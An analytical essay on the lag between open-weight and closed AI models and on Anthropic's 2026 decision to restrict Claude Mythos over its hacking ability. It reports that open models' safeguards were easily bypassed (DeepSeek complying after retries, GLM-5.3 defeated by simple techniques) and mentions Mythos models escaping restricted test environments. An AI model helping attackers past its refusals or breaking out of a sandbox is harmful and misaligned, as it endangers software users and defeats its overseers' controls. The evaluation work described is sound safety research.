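The time between a closed model and an open one that matches it is the time people have to prepare. To measure it, researchers test a new open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did about as well, and compare the release dates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) collected more general measures:

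| Measure | Open model's lag |
|---|---|
| AISI, separate hacking tasks: GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, separate hacking tasks: DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks on whole networks: GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, hacking: open models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, index of general capability | About 4 months |
| Mozilla's calculation from METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |

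Four months sounds short, but it can represent a large difference in ability. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed model can complete tasks about

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open one can. The same data has open models doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the rates come from few models and either could change.

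A model can also lag much further in one skill than it does on average. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser, measuring how far each model got towards a working attack. The best American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 scored far below them but above every other open model, The Decoder reported.

### Scoring the predictions of 2023

Few people on either side gave dates or probabilities around 2023, so the results can only be rough:

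| Prediction | Made by | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People will misuse open models on a large scale | Critics of open release | The models will help, but nobody knows how often people use them to do harm |
| Publishing American weights will cost America its lead | Critics | The lead shrank, mostly by other routes |
| Everyone will soon agree that open-sourcing AI is unwise | Sutskever | Wrong |
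| Many people will build on open models | Advocates of open release | Right |
| Openness will make AI more secure | Advocates | It helps research, but there is little sign of safer models |

Sutskever, among others, expected misuse. He told Patel that he could imagine foreign governments and scammers trying open models, and that he certainly expected them to be interested in the future. The safeguards on these models do little to stop such users. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few more attempts, and that Kimi K3 helped develop attacks without refusing. Attacks using open models can also be cheap. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and would cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could try the weaker DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

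All of this evidence measures what people could do with open models. Nobody knows how much harm people have done with them, because they can run the models on unmonitored private machines. Kapoor and colleagues had good evidence of harm from sexual images as early as 2024. There is no reliable count of the harm from hacking and propaganda, which weakens any claim that the critics have been proved right or wrong.

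The prediction about America's lead became prominent in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with links to the army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in Congress, called for a law that could have stopped American companies from publishing weights, to "keep American AI out of China's hands" (quoted in Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*). The lead did shrink, but by 2026 China's best models were its own, and American companies now complain mostly about distillation from models they had kept closed. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025, and in October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distill Claude. Llama probably helped some Chinese researchers early on, but withholding its weights would not have prevented distillation from closed models.

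Critics who focused on Llama also overlooked what would happen if American companies stopped publishing weights. Developers who wanted a model they could download turned to Chinese models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

Sutskever's prediction about opinion was clearly wrong. In July 2026 more than 200 companies and organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the government not to prohibit open weights. OpenAI signed within days, according to CEPA. Anthropic is not listed as a signatory. The letter doesn't show that opinion has swung to the opposite extreme, since OpenAI and Google still keep their most capable models closed and the letter itself concedes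 that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

Advocates of publishing weights have their best evidence on innovation. In a survey that Mozilla commissioned from or ran with the research firm SlashData, 79 per cent of developers used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. Neither group is an attractive market for a large AI company. Mozilla signed the July letter and is not neutral, but it also reports, against its own case, that projects with open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than those with closed models.

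On security, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) repeats the open-source software saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." This only partly applies to model weights. A programmer can read and correct a faulty line of code, but weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. None of the 16 major open releases that Mozilla examined included the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Developers also cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Still, some safety research needs the weights, including some of AISI's own.

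### Convenient decisions

Nearly every decision in this history suited the company that made it. Openness helped OpenAI recruit in 2016, and by 2023 it was keeping more secret, which helped it compete. By 2025 its business customers wanted models they could adapt, and its lead had narrowed so much that a fully closed approach was harder to justify, as industry insiders told Fortune (2025). Meta reopened its models after they fell behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) interprets that move as a way for Meta to reach people through computers and phones made by other companies. Many signatories of the July letter sell chips or computing services, and would sell more if more organisations ran their own models.

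These motives are a reason to check a company's arguments carefully, but they don't show that the arguments are wrong. DeepSeek's R1 gave OpenAI a commercial motive to publish weights, because customers could already get a good model free. It also gave OpenAI a better safety argument, because a new open model of similar ability would add less to what people could already do. Knowing that the decision was convenient for OpenAI isn't enough to judge whether the safety argument was sound. The tests on gpt-oss are much better evidence, and would be just as good if OpenAI had run them for purely commercial reasons.

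A developer's motive matters more when outsiders can't check its stated reason. For example, OpenAI cited competition as one reason for keeping GPT-4's size secret, and published nothing showing that disclosure would be dangerous. Motives also help predict what a company will do next. Meta praised openness for years before it withheld Muse Spark's weights, so a developer who depends on Meta's models should consider how long openness will suit the company, as well as how sincerely Mark Zuckerberg believes in it.

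### From one model to the next

If no serious harm ever came from Llama, that would be good evidence that publishing the weights of similarly capable models is safe, but weak evidence about much more capable ones.

One of AISI's simulated attacks targets a company network and has 32 steps. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. A criminal who got no further than that would not control the network, so publishing a model like this may do little damage. If the steps were independent, a model with a 90 per cent chance of completing each one would complete all 32 in only about 3 per cent of attempts, while a model with a 98 per cent chance would do so in about half. A developer could therefore publish several models with chances below 90 per cent, see no harm, and then publish one with a 98 per cent chance.

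OpenAI published gpt-oss's weights in August 2025 because the altered model stayed below High in biology. It was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released within weeks of gpt-oss, as High in biology, and offered it only through hosted access. The gpt-oss release was therefore not a reason to publish ChatGPT Agent's weights, because it depended on a test result below High.

The lag between open and closed models has the same weakness as a guide to the future. AISI got its four-month figure by comparing GLM-5.2 with closed models released up to February 2026. In April two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in hacking AISI had ever measured. A lag of four to seven months would put open models with those abilities between August and November, but AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open developers can repeat such a jump. Kimi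 K3's weak results don't settle whether they can, because Moonshot announced it in July, before that period began.

Serious harm from a future open model would not show that earlier releases were mistakes. Meta may have been right to publish Llama in 2023 even if another company would be wrong to publish a far more capable model in 2027.

### Where the two sides still disagree

The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Sutskever argued in 2016 that openness should decrease as AI became more capable. China's emerging policy applies the same idea, as do the thresholds that Meta and OpenAI check before publishing weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release as a middle way. The July letter opposes a prohibition but does not argue that companies should publish every model.

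Critics and advocates of open release disagree about when developers should withhold weights and who should decide. At present the developer usually decides, using its own tests and thresholds. Meta has announced an independent board to oversee its releases. Critics want a stricter limit on what can be released because nobody can recall weights once they are published. Advocates worry that governments would set the limit too low, or that the largest companies would use it to keep out competitors.

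They also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. According to the July letter, defenders need models as capable as those attackers use so they can find weaknesses first. AISI puts more weight on timing. If the best models stay closed for a while, defenders with access can make repairs before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. The answer may depend on the kind of harm. A company with enough staff can repair its software in days, but a hospital with old equipment may take years, and software updates can't protect people from a new disease.

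Withholding weights may achieve little if only one country or company does it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) accepts that open weights pose unusual dangers but argues that an American ban would leave the market to Chinese models, which might be less safe. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet standards for performance and safety. He also thinks China would be more willing to agree to limits if America had comparable models to restrict. The argument is weaker for a model well ahead of every open rival, because withholding its weights does delay access to its abilities.

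People disagree partly about which danger is worse. Lambert and Xu are more worried about a market in which Anthropic and OpenAI control the best AI between them, while critics of open release are more worried that anyone could run a model that helps to build weapons. Sutskever acknowledged in 2023 that the first danger is a reason for open release and the second a reason against it. Better forecasts would not settle how to weigh one against the other.

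Advocates of openness also have different aims. Kelkar (2026) recalls in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* that the free software movement set out to give computer users control over their machines, but ended up mainly helping professional developers. Supporters of open weights today include researchers who want independence from the large laboratories, businesses that want lower prices, and governments that want influence abroad. A licence that charges large companies might suit the researchers but not the businesses. A way to permanently remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology might satisfy all three groups, but Hedlin lists this among the things still to be developed, and OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss made no measurable difference.

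## Was Anthropic right to delay the general release of Claude Mythos in 2026?

Anthropic did not release the weights of Claude Mythos in 2026, so it was deciding who could use the model on its terms, and when. It had a Mythos-class model in February, announced in April that only selected organisations would get access to one, and put a version on general sale in June.

### From February to June

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos on 24 February. Before doing so, it held its first 24-hour review to check that a model would not damage the company's own systems, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out, without human help, how to exploit them.

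A draft announcement leaked before the launch. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted the draft's warning that coming models would exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". The official announcement followed on 7 April. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, would use Claude Mythos Preview for defence, with up to $100 million of free use.

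Anthropic said it restricted the model mainly because of its hacking ability. The same skills help defenders repair software and attackers break into it, and the company wanted defenders to have them first. But according to a footnote in the system card, the restriction was not required by the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and judged that catastrophic risks remained low. Judged on procedure, this is a weakness, because managers more interested in sales could have released the model without breaking the policy.

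Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to sell this version. Anthropic therefore did not cancel a planned launch, although it could presumably have sold a Mythos-class model sooner.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 15 weeks after staff first used Mythos and nine weeks after the Mythos announcement. Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) described it as the first Mythos-class model that anyone could use. The US export controls took it offline from 12 June until 1 July.

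### Who expected the jump?

A forecaster who extended the existing trend would have expected a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview in about November 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months. Participants in the 2025 AI Digest survey had also underestimated progress on Cybench.

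Anthropic had evidence before outsiders did that Claude Mythos would be very capable, but by its account this came from early signs during training rather than a forecast made beforehand. The model's gains exceeded the company's previous trend. Anthropic also admitted finding oversights late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model.

Anthropic overestimated how long its rivals would take to release similar models. In April, Axios reported Graham's forecast that they would do so in six to 18 months, but also that OpenAI was already finalising such a model. AISI soon found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested, and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

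Epoch AI found that people who concluded Mythos was nothing special had often compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos, or used benchmarks on which both models scored close to full marks. The version that Anthropic gave its partners was better, completing one of AISI's simulations in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Even so, by 23 June, 11 weeks after Graham's forecast, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

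### What the tests could show

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a way of using the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. The evidence that Mythos was a large advance is much better for building exploits than for finding flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability to both turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one. Epoch AI reached a similar view from public benchmarks.

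It is less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for an enormous search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thought Mythos's main advantages at finding flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

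The tests also could not show how much damage criminals would do with the model. AISI noted that the simulated networks had no active defenders and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Anthropic had good evidence of what a skilled user could do with Mythos, but could only guess how many attackers would use it and whether companies would install patches in time.

### How much did defenders repair?

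By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found using an older Claude model on an earlier version. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws and considered 400 of them serious.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects and keeps a public ledger of what it has reported to them. These are the totals that Anthropic gave in May, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gave in September, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gave in November:

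| Date | Possible flaws found | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 75 (serious flaws only) |
| Early September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

By November, the ledger listed about 5,080 distinct flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, who had fixed about 4 per cent of them. The ledger probably undercounts repairs, since Anthropic's dashboard already showed 421 in September. It also leaves out flaws that partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271, more than the ledger's November total for repairs. But Anthropic overstated how serious the flaws were. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and maintainers 51.3 per cent. In November, curl's maintainer had checked 34 of 45 new reports and found that 19 were not security flaws.

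The delay was also short by the usual timetable for repairs. Researchers who find a flaw normally keep it private for up to 90 days so that the software's owner can fix it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, that period had not ended for flaws found after 11 March. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

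The delay gave large companies time to fix much of their own software, but volunteers could fix only a little of theirs. A longer delay would have helped the volunteers only if someone had also provided more people to check reports and write fixes. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

### Safeguards, and what waiting cost

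The better argument for the delay is that Anthropic did not yet have adequate safeguards. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5. It had been planning since April to develop new filters on its weaker Opus models first, so it had more than those 18 days to work on them.

It is harder to judge how well the filters work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques for getting round safeguards did not work on the protected Claude models tested. This is useful evidence, but it comes from Anthropic, which sells the models, and determined attackers do not limit themselves to simple techniques.

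Dario Amodei wrote in October, in a post that Constantin reported, that by waiting Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He was answering a critic and listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially, so he had a reason to emphasise the loss. The claim is plausible, since OpenAI caught up on some tests that June, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how much revenue the company lost.

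### The critics

Marcus had called the April announcement a routine of "scare, hype, release", and the release followed two months later. The restriction did bring Anthropic publicity, and calling a product dangerously good at something also advertises it. But hype alone can't explain the results at AISI, a government body, or the flaws that Mozilla fixed. The warning was about a model without filters, so releasing Fable 5 would contradict it only if Fable 5's filters did not work.

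A more serious objection is that a private company decided who would be protected first. Anthropic's partners included some of the richest companies in the world. One partner, a bank, used Mythos to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, a benefit that small banks without access did not get. There is a fair case for starting with companies whose software billions of people use, since everyone gains when they repair it, but that reasoning does not apply to a bank checking its own payments.

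Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the restrictions kept the best model from defenders while attackers got near-frontier models they could run in secret. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged it about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By then government restrictions were also limiting defenders' access, so Anthropic was not solely responsible.

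Saxe's point is strongest for companies that maintain their own code. Business customers used Anthropic's security tool with Opus 4.7, a model already on sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after the tool's release. Many more companies could have done the same with Mythos. Wider access might have made things worse for volunteers, who already had more reports than they could handle. In April, Anthropic could have offered Mythos to more companies for use on their own code, though each new customer would have been another possible route for misuse.

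### GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find software flaws. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The reporters Baptista and Chen noted that Z.ai's plan to start with selected partners echoed Anthropic's language. They quoted one observer who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing weights.

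How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos depends on the test. The first two rows come from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* and the third from Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working exploit | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
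| Exploits built in 410 attempts | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) |

The first row is weak evidence because Epoch AI considers CyberGym nearly saturated. The other two rows are harder to reconcile, although they compare GLM-5.3 with different versions of Mythos. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was below those of the leading closed models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). GLM-5.3 therefore seems close to Mythos Preview at some, but not all, of the work that worried Anthropic.

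GLM-5.3's safeguards gave little protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic has an interest in showing that a rival's open model is dangerous, but people with the weights can in any case train away its refusals.

If GLM-5.3 was a fair substitute for Mythos, selling Mythos to everyone on 7 April with filters that did not work would have given attackers such a model about 20 weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Waiting until June accounts for nine of those weeks, and the other 11 depend on whether Fable 5's filters held. Anthropic's decisions gave defenders almost five months if the filters held, and about two months if they failed at once. If GLM-5.3 is not a fair substitute, attackers may still lack an equivalent, and the filters, if they work, have protected people for longer.

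A nine-week delay can be worthwhile even if a rival appears after 20 weeks. Each flaw repaired before then is one fewer for attackers to use, so even a partial repair effort has some value. But according to Anthropic's ledger, most of the open-source flaws it had reported were still unrepaired when GLM-5.3 arrived.

### Have there been more attacks?

None of these accounts compares the number of attacks before June with the number afterwards. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, told Poireault in November that attackers were exploiting almost none of the flaws that Glasswing had made public. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

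Both observations are some evidence against the worst fears of April. They are weaker evidence about the delay, since attackers may have ignored the published flaws because people had already repaired them. Victims may also take months to discover a break-in and may never learn which model the attacker used. Even a reliably measured rise in attacks after June would not show that Fable 5 had caused it, because GLM-5.2 came out a week later and GLM-5.3 in August.

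### Compared with GPT-2

Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI did in 2019. OpenAI had imagined how people might misuse GPT-2, and its partners tested some of those ideas after the announcement. Before its own announcement, Anthropic had found real flaws in widely used software and built working exploits for some of them. Anthropic's partners also used the delay to repair the weaknesses that an attacker would use, while OpenAI's partners mainly studied the problem.

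OpenAI had a stronger argument from irreversibility because it was deciding whether to publish weights, which it could not take back, while Anthropic could have offered hosted access and switched it off if something went wrong. But switching off access would not undo a break-in or stop an attacker from using an exploit they had already built. In April Anthropic also had no filters it trusted to stop attackers, so even if it monitored users, it would often have discovered the harm too late.

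Neither OpenAI with GPT-2 nor Anthropic with Mythos was far ahead. Two students published a copy of GPT-2 after six months. OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which was close to an early Mythos, within weeks, and Z.ai published the roughly comparable GLM-5.3 in less than five months. If OpenAI's filters are also good, GLM-5.3 did more than GPT-5.5 to reduce the value of withholding Mythos, because GLM-5.3 is public and OpenAI hosts GPT-5.5 itself.

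On the evidence available in April, Anthropic was right not to sell Mythos to everyone. It had shown that the model could do something dangerous, it lacked safeguards it trusted, and it had a practical use for the time a delay would provide. That holds whether or not criminals would have caused a disaster. Its choice of partners is harder to defend, because it could probably have included more companies able to repair their own code.

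### The pause in November

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not release new frontier models to the public until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. About three weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had rolled out Mythos 5.2, which it said was better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of restricted test environments (Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

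Critics could take the pause as an admission that the filters were never good enough and that Anthropic released Fable 5 too early. The pause would also make sense if the filters were adequate for Fable 5 but would not be for a more capable successor. Outsiders could tell which explanation is right if Anthropic published how often people had got past the filters since June and what those people did next.

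It is too early to say whether the June release was right, because that depends on those filters. It is also too early to judge how much harm GLM-5.3 will do, since it has been public for only three months, or whether Glasswing will leave open-source software safer once maintainers have worked through several thousand reports. The value of the November pause, now a few days old, will depend on how much the filters improve and whether other developers release comparable models in the meantime.
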